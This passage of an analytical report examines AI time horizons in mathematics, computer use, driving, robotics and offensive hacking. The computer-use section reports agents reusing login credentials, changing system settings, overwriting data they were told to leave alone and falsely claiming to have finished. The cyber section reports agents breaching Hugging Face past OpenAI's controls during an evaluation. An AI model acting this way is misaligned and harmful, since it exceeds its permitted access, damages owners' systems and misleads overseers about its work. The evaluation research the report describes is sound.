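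METR then divided each time by the estimated chance that a strong contestant, one of roughly the top 250 in the United States, would get the question right. That chance ran from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last. The hardest question therefore counts as a task of about four hours, although the exam lasts three. Without this correction, no question would be longer than 24 minutes, and the horizon of an hour or more would be an extrapolation. METR notes that the best contestants would have given shorter task lengths, but it chose a slightly lower standard to keep Mock AIME roughly comparable with the other benchmarks.

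The four-hour maximum also explains why the benchmark was useful for such a short time. If the time horizon starts at 100 minutes and doubles every three months, it passes four hours in less than four months. Forecasters could see from the doubling time that AI was improving quickly at contest mathematics, but the questions would have become too easy before they could confirm the trend over a longer period.

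LiveCodeBench sorts its problems into easy, medium and hard groups, which let METR estimate the slope, β. The estimate was much steeper than the 0.6 METR assumes elsewhere. METR suspects that the hard problems are harder for reasons mostly unrelated to how long they take. When METR ignored the three groups and used only total scores with the standard slope, it greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini.

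The slope also affects comparisons of growth. Suppose a new model's odds of success on every task are four times its predecessor's. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon becomes five times as long, but with a slope of 1.2, it only slightly more than doubles. Two domains could therefore show different doubling times even if models improved by the same amount in both. This may explain part of the spread in doubling times between two and six months, and gaps in the data may explain another part. The earliest model with a LiveCodeBench score was Claude 3 Haiku, and METR thinks the larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have done much better, which would have raised the starting point and made growth look slower.

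Model scores on GPQA Diamond rose from little better than guessing to near the top of the benchmark in two years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists 35% for Claude 2 in July 2023, 49% for GPT-4o in August 2024 and 87% for Grok 4 in July 2025. METR found what looked like a strong link between how long a question took people and how often GPT-4 Turbo got it wrong, but a weak link for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

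The other contest benchmarks have since saturated too. The best models answer nearly every question correctly, and the remaining errors no longer distinguish one model from another. The same questions therefore can't be used to update the 2025 horizons for this group.

### Why research mathematics has no agreed horizon

FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, might have filled the gap. In 2025, METR named it as a good candidate for human timing because it left much more room for models to improve. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reported that the best score had risen from about 10% to about 25% in less than a year. A benchmark on which models succeed a quarter of the time is well suited to estimating a time horizon, provided someone has timed people on the problems. "Hours or days" is too vague for this purpose,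 since four working days is eight times as long as four hours.

In September 2026 Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared the benchmark's hardest set of problems, Tier 4, saturated. Timing mathematicians on those problems now would only give a minimum time horizon for the best models, though it could still be used to estimate the horizons of older ones.

Open problems have become the new test, especially the hundreds left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Elsewhere in mathematics, Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that AI helped settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years. In November 2026, thezvi's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A newsletter is weak evidence for a result of that size, but a solution to any famous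 problem would be just as hard to convert into a time horizon.

Open problems have no human completion times, because no person has solved them. METR's rule for software requires times from successful human attempts, so it can't assign an open problem a length. Its correction for competition problems would divide by a success rate of zero, making the length infinite, so a model that solved one open problem would have an infinite horizon.

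The age of a problem can't substitute for the time people spent working on it. A problem open for eighty-seven years may have received several careers' worth of serious work or only a few dozen afternoons, and mathematicians don't usually record their hours. Some of Erdős's problems have resisted strong mathematicians for decades, while others may have stayed open mainly because few people tried them. Experts' attempts range from days to years, so the same list of solved problems could imply very different time horizons depending on which attempts are counted.

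After a proof appears, one could ask experts how long they would have needed to find it. But they would already know that a proof exists and which idea works, and discovering this is often most of the difficulty, so their estimates would probably be too low by an unknown amount.

Estimating a horizon also requires a success rate, and so a record of failures. Developers announce the problems their models solve and have little reason to list every problem the models tried. A fixed list such as Erdős's helps, because anyone can count the problems that remain open, though not the attempts each model made. Another difficulty is that METR's horizons describe what an agent does alone, whereas both reports above credit people and AI together. A mathematician who chooses the problem, notices a promising approach and discards the bad ones may be doing the part of the work with the longest horizon.

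The lack of a time horizon estimate for research mathematics doesn't mean that AI is weak at it. Solving even a few well-known open problems would suggest that AI can do some work that takes experts months or years. But a time horizon is based on how often AI succeeds at typical problems of a given length, and a forecaster couldn't infer that rate from a few solved problems.

### Do checkable answers explain the lead?

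Programs, equations and exam questions can all be given to a model as text, and a computer can usually check the answers. This makes them suitable for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to good scores more likely. Reinforcement learning needs a huge number of scored attempts, so scoring has to be quick. A computer can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one instantly, whereas judging a proposed research direction might take a year.

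The usual explanation for why software and mathematics lead is that developers could train for them in this way. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check.

METR's software horizon has grown faster since 2024, and OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, late that year. Bengio and colleagues say that developers now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in all major general-purpose models, and that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs. Together with the timing, this points to the training method as the cause, since the most obvious alternative is that developers built bigger models.

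But checkable answers cannot fully explain why horizons are longer in these domains. METR notes that benchmark tasks in general are nearly always cheap to run and score. This is also true of the computer-use benchmarks in its comparison, yet horizons there were far shorter.

Text input doesn't fully explain why models have longer time horizons in software and mathematics than in computer use. WebArena, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, can give the model a web page as structured text, so the model doesn't have to interpret an image or aim a mouse. In early 2025, models' horizons on WebArena were still about 50 times shorter than in software and mathematics.

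One exception within programming is WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that a computer can score, on which Epoch AI found no acceleration in progress. Models cannot use external tools on this benchmark, and Epoch AI suggests that progress may not have accelerated because developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on this kind of setup. It also cautions that only about a year of data predates the reasoning models, which makes a change of speed hard to detect. If Epoch AI's explanation is right, acceleration depends on whether developers have trained for a task, and a checkable answer only makes that training possible.

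Evidence from real technical work is mixed. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The explanation predicts this, since a model trained to pass tests might neglect whatever the tests leave out. OpenAI's breakdown of its own research tasks fits less well. Its agents did much worse at writing code for the systems that serve finished models than at monitoring training runs, even though such code can be tested automatically for correctness and speed. The serving tasks may be longer or may require more knowledge of OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI has not shown which.

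Naam calculates 80% horizons of about nine minutes on real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, a gap he attributes to the messiness of real work. Some of it probably comes from whose time is measured. Correcting for the 5- to 18-fold difference in how long newcomers and insiders take would reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to between two- and sevenfold. The rest could reflect work that is harder to check, but unclear instructions and missing context would have the same effect.

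The measured domains also reflect a selection effect. METR needs an automatic score to run a thousand attempts at reasonable cost, so nearly all the domains with a measured horizon have checkable answers. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage that Witkin quotes, that automatic scoring also restricts the form of an answer and reduces the need for value judgments. METR adds that people may build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, which would make overall AI progress look faster than it is.

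Rapid growth therefore seems to require checkable answers, which software, mathematics and science questions all had early. It also seems to require plenty of material for models to learn from, and these domains already had enormous amounts of written code, proofs and explanations. Other domains could eventually meet both conditions. A developer that builds enough practice tasks with automatic scoring can start the same kind of training in a lagging domain, so the horizon there may be short partly because developers have only recently tried.

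## Computer use, vision, driving and robotics

In METR's 2025 comparison, AI had its shortest time horizons in operating a computer through windows, menus and buttons. METR took the data from the OSWorld and WebArena benchmarks.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) tests agents on 369 tasks on a real desktop, such as taking the subtitles out of a video and saving them as a separate file. At each step, the agent receives a screenshot and replies with code that moves the mouse, clicks on a particular pixel or presses keys. This repeats until the agent signals that it has finished or runs out of steps, and a script then checks the state of the machine. The best model completed 12% of the tasks, while students who had never used the software completed 72%, with a median time of 112 seconds.

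*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on 812 tasks in working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. An agent doesn't need vision, because it can read each page as structured text in which every link and button has a number. For example, it can add an item to the basket by naming button 1582. The paper's best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of the tasks, compared with 78% for people.

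METR found that horizons on these benchmarks in early 2025 were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and mathematics, but were growing at a similar rate. METR is very uncertain about the OSWorld figure in particular, because the leaderboard gave only total scores. It took the human times from the distribution that Xie and colleagues published.

### From a gap in length to a lag in time

If two domains grow at the same steady rate, a gap between their horizons corresponds to a fixed delay:

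lag = log₂(gap) × doubling time

At four months per doubling, a 50-fold gap (5.6 doublings) amounts to almost 23 months, and METR's range of 40 to 100 gives 21 to 27 months. The doubling time matters more than the exact size of the gap. At seven months per doubling, the same 50-fold gap amounts to more than three years, and at 20 months, over nine years.

The formula can estimate how long ago software was where computer use is now, using software's past doubling time. Estimating when computer use will reach today's software horizon requires the future doubling time of computer use, which nobody knows. The two answers agree only if both domains keep growing at one shared rate.

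The backward-looking answer can be checked against METR's software record. One fiftieth of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon is 72 seconds. GPT-4 had a software horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, so software had already passed 72 seconds a little over two years before METR made its comparison.

Some domains do not share a growth rate. Epoch AI relays a speculative calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that chess programs had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s. Nobody could have used that figure and a doubling time to predict when AI would be able to do an hour of programming. Estimating one domain's horizon from another's is more reasonable for computer use and software because the same general-purpose models do both.

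### Why the horizons were short

Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts by AI agents at computer tasks and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The agents often described the right step in their code comments but then clicked in the wrong place.

Later results support this explanation. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) is the company's copy of results that the OSWorld team has checked. In July 2025, OpenAI's o3 completed 23% of the tasks by itself and 51% when a small additional model located things on the screen for it. The additional model didn't make o3 better at planning, so much of o3's failure must have come from not knowing where to click.

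But inaccurate clicking can't explain the similarly short horizons on WebArena, where agents choose a button by its number. Zhou and colleagues suspected that their agents were poor at exploring a site and recovering from mistakes. OSWorld provides a hint of this too. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 a text list of everything on the screen, with positions, it scored about twice as high as the best models using only screenshots, but still failed 88% of tasks.

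*Cross-domain time horizon*, a preliminary version of METR's comparison, guessed that models were good at absorbing a lot of information but bad at acting coherently. A commenter replied that poor vision and mouse control were more likely to blame. The o3 result supports the commenter's explanation and WebArena supports the original guess, so both are probably partly right.

A lack of training data may explain why models were weak at both. Programmers publish their finished code, but hardly anyone publishes a record of each click they made while formatting a slide. Xie and colleagues suggest that agents did badly on such tasks because the internet has so few of these records.

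The early tests also allowed agents few steps. Xie and colleagues set the limit at 15. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later scored 43% on OSWorld-Verified with 15 steps and 63% with 100, so some of the early agents may have failed because they ran out of steps.

### What has happened since 2025

AI can now do most of the two-minute tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 36% on OSWorld-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 63% in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 86% in August 2026. The top score is 90%, from an agent that can also run code. The last two scores are well above the students' 72%, although an experienced user would presumably have beaten the students too.

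Progress on OSWorld was still slower than Epoch AI expected. In 2025, when the best score was 42.5%, Epoch predicted that it would exceed 85% by the end of the year. The best verified score that December was 73%, and no system on the leaderboard passed 85% until July 2026.

METR's method can turn these scores into rough horizons. Xie and colleagues report the share of tasks that took people under one minute, one to three minutes, and longer. Suppose typical tasks in these groups take 40 seconds, 100 seconds and seven minutes, and the slope is 0.6. After METR's correction for human failures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score implies a horizon of about 80 seconds. This is one 45th of its software horizon, close to METR's own ratio. Claude Fable 5's score implies about half an hour, which is 4.5 doublings in a year and a half, or one every four months.

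The half-hour figure is uncertain because the score is near the top of the benchmark. GPT-4V's results on the three groups in 2024 suggest a slope closer to 0.4, which would raise Claude Fable 5's horizon to about an hour and a quarter.

Harder tasks give a better test. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as those in the first version. In one task, the agent has to claim the costs of a conference trip, which involves reading the expenses policy, finding receipts in an email inbox, checking them against bank records, looking up an employee number in an old claim, and filling in a form with the right attachments.

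The benchmark has two scores. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed, whereas full completion requires passing all of them. One agent spent 493 steps on the expenses claim and submitted it with a wrong detail in the daily allowances and some images missing. It earned a partial score of 76% but did not complete the task. A time horizon is based on success or failure, so full completion is the relevant score.

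In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. *OSWorld 2.0* also breaks down full completion by the time people need:

| Human time | Number of tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24% | 20% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% |
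| 163 minutes to 6 hours | 17 | 0% | 0% |

Both models failed most tasks even in the group with the shortest tasks, so their 50% horizons are probably well below 45 minutes. Their success rates barely change over the first three groups and then drop sharply, which does not look much like METR's smooth curve. But each group has only about 20 tasks, so one more or one fewer success changes a group's rate by four to six percentage points.

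*OSWorld 2.0* argues that horizon trends from software carry over only partially to computer use. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, 44% were hard for agents and only 11% were easy. A person closes a moving pop-up without thinking, while an agent that sees only occasional screenshots may miss it repeatedly. These results are a good reason to distrust any single horizon for computer use. The 44% somewhat overstates the problem, though, because it is based on an average over five models, two of which did badly on nearly everything.

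Newer models do better. GPT-5.6 Sol fully completed 27% of the tasks, with a partial score of 63%, in a run by Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's co-authors, listed by Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results. *OSWorld 2.0* reports success rates by length rather than a horizon, but the 27% allows a rough calculation. With a slope of 0.6, GPT-5.6 Sol would have a horizon of about 25 minutes. METR's most cautious figure for the same model in software is 11.3 hours, 27 times as long. With a slope of 0.3, the computer-use horizon would be less than ten minutes, and the software horizon would be more than 70 times as long.

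So the gap between computer use and software seems to remain, although both horizons have grown. In early 2025, a 50-fold gap and a four-month doubling time implied that computer use would reach one hour, the software horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, around the start of 2027. A horizon of about half an hour in mid-2026 would roughly match that projection. Both estimates are too rough to show whether the gap has narrowed a little, but they suggest that computer use has probably neither caught up nor stalled.

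The most recent results are partial scores, which don't measure how often the models finished a task. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), which also ranks Yutori's own agent, had Claude Fable 5.1 at 78% in early September, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 73% and Claude Opus 5 at 71%. These scores may not be fully comparable. OpenAI compares Astra's score with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Steel.dev says OpenAI measured Sol on a subset of the tasks.

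### From missed clicks to lost details

The reasons agents fail have changed as tasks have become longer. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents are now competent at individual clicks and commands, but they forget instructions, overlook messages that arrive while they are working, guess when they should ask the user, and submit work without checking it. They spend less than 7% of their effort on fixing mistakes.

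XLANG Lab had GPT-5.5 label what went wrong in each attempt, and people then verified the labels. Problems with seeing or using the screen appeared in 20% of GPT-5.5's own attempts and 46% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Stopping too early or wrongly claiming to have finished appeared in about 80% of each model's attempts. An attempt could have several labels, and a model can avoid some screen problems by using the screen less. Still, for tasks of an hour or more, the guess about incoherent action now looks better than the guess about the mouse.

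The boundary between software and computer use is also becoming less clear, because agents can use code to do some tasks that people do with a screen and mouse. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, files or other programmatic methods in 71% of its attempts. In one task, it passed a browser game by injecting a script that read the picture and pressed the keys. But in another, it edited a spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone.

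GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their attempts, for example by forcing programs to close, changing system settings or reusing login credentials. Some of these shortcuts would worry a system's owner. XLANG Lab attributes the bypassing to a drive to finish the task when something gets in the way, so it is weak evidence that the models have any further aim. But a short time horizon for using a screen properly is a poor guide to how far an agent could get by improper means.

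### Interactive visual puzzles

Video benchmarks can't measure a time horizon for vision, because video length does not predict difficulty. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive visual puzzles, tests something closer to computer use. The player has to work out the rules by trial and error. People can solve all of the puzzles, but the best AI score when the benchmark came out in March 2026 was 0.5%.

MindStudio, an AI company, lists scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, but warns that the method used to get the last score makes it less impressive than it looks. The jump from 30.2% to 99.9% may therefore come partly from how the test was run and partly from a better model.

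ARC-AGI-3 scores are not time horizons. METR suggested measuring a horizon by timing people on visual puzzles such as the ARC-AGI series, but noted that the designers of some of these puzzles deliberately chose problems that are harder for AI than for people. A horizon measured on such puzzles might be a poor guide to AI performance on ordinary work.

### Driving

A drive has no natural point at which it counts as a completed task, so METR instead measured how long Tesla's Full Self-Driving system runs before a disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the driver, who must stay at the wheel, takes over or the system hands back control. METR counts an hour without a disengagement as success on an hour-long task.

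If disengagements happen at a constant rate, with a mean time of m between them, the chance of driving for a time t without one is e^(−t/m). This equals 50% when t is m × ln 2, or about 0.69m. A car with a mean of 60 minutes has a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes.

The data come from a website that combines surveys with two tracking apps. METR converted miles into minutes by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, and gave the two equal weight. It found a doubling time of about 20 months, five times as long as in software. In the preliminary version, Tesla improved sixfold in three years, or doubled about every 14 months, so the estimate depends a good deal on how one handles the data. Drivers may also turn the system on only where they expect it to work well, which would lengthen the measured horizon.

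In the preliminary comparison, Tesla's horizon was of the same order as the software horizon but grew much more slowly. Over 20 months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold while driving's doubles once, so two horizons that start level end up 16-fold apart. The gap in length is large for computer use, but the lag in time may stay constant, whereas the gap in driving would keep growing.

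A 50% horizon is also far too lenient a standard for a car. To have only a one-in-10,000 chance of a disengagement in an hour, a car would need a mean of 10,000 hours between disengagements. Getting there from a mean of one hour would take 13 doublings, or 22 years at Tesla's rate. This shows how much longer a domain can take to automate when failures have serious consequences, but it isn't a forecast of when the cars will be safe, because most disengagements would not have led to a crash.

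Tesla may also be the wrong company to measure. METR thinks that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead, but Waymo has published data on crashes and injuries, not the disengagement data that METR's method needs. *Cross-domain time horizon* mentions a claim of one disengagement every 17,000 miles but gives it little weight, because nobody has defined what counts as a disengagement. If disengagements were counted the same way as in Tesla's figures, the claim would imply a horizon of nearly 400 hours at city speeds. The 20-month doubling time therefore describes only Tesla's system, and the best driving AI could have a very different horizon and growth rate.

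### Robotics

METR's only robotics benchmark was RLBench, in which a simulated robot arm handles objects. METR used the 18 tasks on which researchers usually compare models, and treated the length of each task's demonstration as the human time. Its summary of results gives no horizon or doubling time for robots, and METR lists success rates for individual RLBench tasks among the data it would still like to have. Those rates are needed to check whether longer tasks are harder for the arm. A short task that needs a precise grip may well be harder than a long one that needs only pushing.

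Human time is also ambiguous for robot tasks. A person can fold a shirt by hand in a few seconds, but might need several minutes to do it by controlling a robot arm remotely. If a robot folds the shirt successfully half the time, its horizon is a few seconds by the first measure and several minutes by the second. The first is more useful for asking whether robots could replace human workers. The second is better for judging the robot's control software, because the person and the AI use the same hardware. A comparison between robots and other domains would have to use one measure throughout.

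Robots must also respond to surroundings that change while they are acting. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, a pop-up moves after the agent takes a screenshot but before it clicks, so the click misses the close button. A desktop agent can usually try again, but a robot that reaches too late for a falling glass cannot, and someone has to clean up before the next attempt. This makes repeated trials slow and expensive, both for measuring time horizons and for the kind of training that has lengthened them in software.

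## Offensive cybersecurity

Offensive cybersecurity, or hacking, means finding weaknesses in computer systems and using them to break in. It is easier to test than robotics because an attempt against a practice system is easy to repeat and a program can check immediately whether it worked. Hacking is also dangerous in itself, since breaking into a company's network already does harm, while a long time horizon in mathematics matters for risk only if someone later uses the mathematics to do harm.

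### Three measurements

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), a self-funded hobby project, applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five benchmarks. About two thirds were short terminal commands that take an expert between one second and four minutes. The longer tasks all came from capture-the-flag contests, in which competitors break into a prepared system or file to find a hidden piece of text. Each model had one attempt at each task, with at most 15 or 25 actions on the contest problems. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and horizons were doubling roughly every five months.

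Six minutes was about a tenth of METR's software horizon at the time. Some of that gap may be real, since one wrong step can ruin a break-in without showing the model what went wrong, while a programmer usually gets an error message. But the estimates of how long the tasks take people probably explain a lot of it. Peters, a software engineer, made most of them with help from an AI model. His main reference was CyBench, a benchmark that records how long the fastest team in each contest took. Such teams are probably much quicker than the professionals METR hires, and several people may have worked on a problem at once. Peters agreed with a reader that this could be a significant reason for the low figure.

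Other flaws would have made the horizon too long. Peters was nearly certain that many of the tasks were in the models' training data, and before he restricted the models' web access, he caught them searching for published solutions.

Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, followed with a larger study. It isn't independent of the first, because Peters credits his grants with the formation of Lyptus on his grant page, *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, a newsletter on AI research, reports that Lyptus used Peters's five benchmarks and two more built on vulnerabilities in real software. Ten offensive-security professionals calibrated the time estimates for the study's 291 tasks. The 50% horizon was 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex. The doubling time was 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months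 since 2024, and both models were above both trend lines.

An increase from six minutes to 3.2 hours is five doublings in about ten months, far faster than either study's doubling time. Projecting back from 3.2 hours at 5.7 months per doubling gives the best models of April 2025 a horizon of about an hour, ten times what Peters measured. So changes in the tasks, human times and budgets probably account for more of the increase than better models do.

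The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, often before their release, has its own suite of narrow hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 80% horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, including both what the model reads and what it writes. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months.

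| | Peters, mid-2025 | Lyptus Research, early 2026 | AISI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 552, from five benchmarks | 291, from seven benchmarks | AISI's own suite |
| Human times | mostly one engineer's AI-assisted estimates | estimates calibrated with ten professionals | timed experts for over a third, expert estimates for the rest |
| Limit per task | 15 or 25 actions on contest problems | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
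| Success rate | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Example of a horizon | 6 minutes (best models) | 3.2 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Doubling time | 5 months | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 | 8 months, revised to 4.7 |

The estimates in the last two columns differ by less than a factor of two after adjusting for reliability level and release date, although AISI and Lyptus used different tasks and different experts. With a slope of 0.6, AISI's 16 minutes at 80% reliability corresponds to about 80 minutes at 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out about four months before Opus 4.6, and following Lyptus's trend back that far from 3.2 hours gives a little under two hours.

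Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved the suite's six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The longest takes 12 hours, so the suite can't put an upper limit on the model's horizon, and AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

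AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% software horizon since late 2024, so hacking and software horizons seem to be growing at about the same rate. Their lengths are harder to compare. METR's software horizon for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, nearly four times Lyptus's hacking horizon for the same model, but Lyptus's token limit could explain much of that difference.

### What a token limit does to a horizon

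A model that reaches its token limit fails the task, even if it was close to finishing. Long tasks usually need more tokens, so a limit mainly removes successes on long tasks, which determine a strong model's horizon.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised the token limit from two million to ten million. At 5.7 months per doubling, this 3.4-fold increase is equivalent to ten months of progress, without any change to the model.

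The budget alone may not account for all of this gain. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the findings, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. Some of the gain may therefore be luck on the second attempt. Rerunning the same failures with two million tokens would show how much is luck.

AISI also found that token budgets affected results when it tested seven models on simulated networks. Each tenfold increase in tokens added a similar amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off at 100 million. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Recent models gained the most from large budgets, so a fixed limit holds them back more than older models. Such a limit would therefore make time horizons look too short and their growth look too slow.

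AISI keeps its token limit because, without one, models succeed too often on its narrow tasks for it to calculate a horizon. The limit also lets it compare models from different years. But an attacker could afford far more tokens. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that one model's runs in a later AISI test used a median of 73 million tokens and cost a median of $168. At that price, 2.5 million tokens cost about $6 and ten million cost about $23, while ten hours of a security professional's time costs many times as much.

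The same problem affects horizons in other domains, including computer use, where a higher step limit raised scores on OSWorld-Verified. A horizon therefore describes a model with a particular budget, and horizons in two domains are comparable only if the budgets are comparable. Different budgets could easily explain a fourfold difference between software and hacking, but probably not a 50-fold difference between software and computer use. At the rate Lyptus found, closing a 50-fold gap would take about 170 times as many tokens.

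That rate may not hold outside hacking. *Beyond Success Rate*, a July 2026 paper, compared hacking contest problems with investigations of past attacks. Extra compute helped on the contest problems but did not help the investigations in the same way. A hacker can often tell when an attempt has worked, which makes further attempts worthwhile, but an investigator may not know whether anything is left to find. Evaluators therefore can't correct every published horizon by multiplying it by 3.4. They would have to run each domain's tasks at several compute budgets and report how the horizon changes.

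Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run for as many tokens as they can pay for, may soon give outsiders the same skills without a developer's restrictions. Lyptus found that the open-weight GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. Lyptus's estimate of the doubling time is also 5.7 months, so GLM-5's horizon would be about half as long as theirs. AISI reports that a later version, GLM-5.2, matched models released four months earlier on AISI's narrow tasks.

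### Whole attacks

Real attacks require many such tasks in sequence. AISI tests whether models can do this with cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to get from a starting point to a goal. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small corporate network with no active defenders. AISI first estimated that an expert would need 14 hours to complete it, but the estimate in later reports is about 20. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. Zero Energy, which AISI reported on in December 2026, simulates a company network with stronger security.

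| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-4o | 1.7 of 32 steps on average, with 10 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8 of 32 steps on average, with 10 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
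| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | never finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | finished in all 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | finished in all 12 runs |

Counting steps can exaggerate progress. The best run up to February 2026 completed 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, or 69%, but those steps accounted for only about six of the estimated 14 hours.

GPT-5.5's results suggest that a whole attack is harder than a single task of similar length. With 2.5 million tokens, it succeeded every time on five of AISI's six longest tasks, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. If its true success rate on ten-hour tasks were 95%, then with a slope of 0.6 it should succeed about 91% of the time on a 20-hour task. But it finished The Last Ones in only 30% of attempts, although AISI's range tests allow up to 100 million tokens. One network isn't enough to establish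 a general rule, but an earlier model showed the same pattern. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reported in *Model Evaluation* that GPT-5.2-Codex did well on separate tasks but completed none of its multi-stage scenarios.

The newest models have less trouble with long sequences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with no planted way in, so the models had to find one that AISI didn't know about. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took just over 15 hours, compared with almost 43 for GPT-6 Astra.

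The change from no successes to only successes may show less progress than it seems to. If repeated attempts tend to end the same way, as Nguyen and Fithian found for software, twelve successes on Zero Energy may be closer to passing one task than twelve. It would also be hard to estimate how many hours Zero Energy would take a human, because an expert making the estimate would first have to find a way in.

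AISI also made the test easier than it intended. It explained, in a statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, that a configuration mistake gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start, though no login details. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

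Avoiding detection could make a real attack last much longer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites data from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders stayed in a network before being detected. About 42% of intrusions went undetected for up to a week, 20% for eight to 30 days, and 27% for one to six months. The remaining 12% or so took longer to detect, some more than a year.

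These durations are in calendar days, so a three-month intrusion may have involved only a few days of work followed by waiting. But neither the horizons nor these ranges measure the ability to stay hidden while defenders search, so a model with a horizon of several weeks on hacking tasks could still get caught on its first day.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. Activant Capital's *Cyber Risk is Going to Peak* (2026) says OpenAI was running an internal evaluation, deliberately without cyber safeguards, when GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model got past both OpenAI's controls and Hugging Face's. OpenAI did not know about the breach at the time. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says the intrusion involved previously unknown vulnerabilities and that the agents carried out every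 stage of the attack without human direction.

Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol alone would not have made this look likely. The model never finished Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it had clear limitations against hardened targets and did worse on tasks that required long, consistent reasoning. The unreleased model may have done the hardest parts, and Hugging Face's systems may have been easier to enter than Zero Energy.

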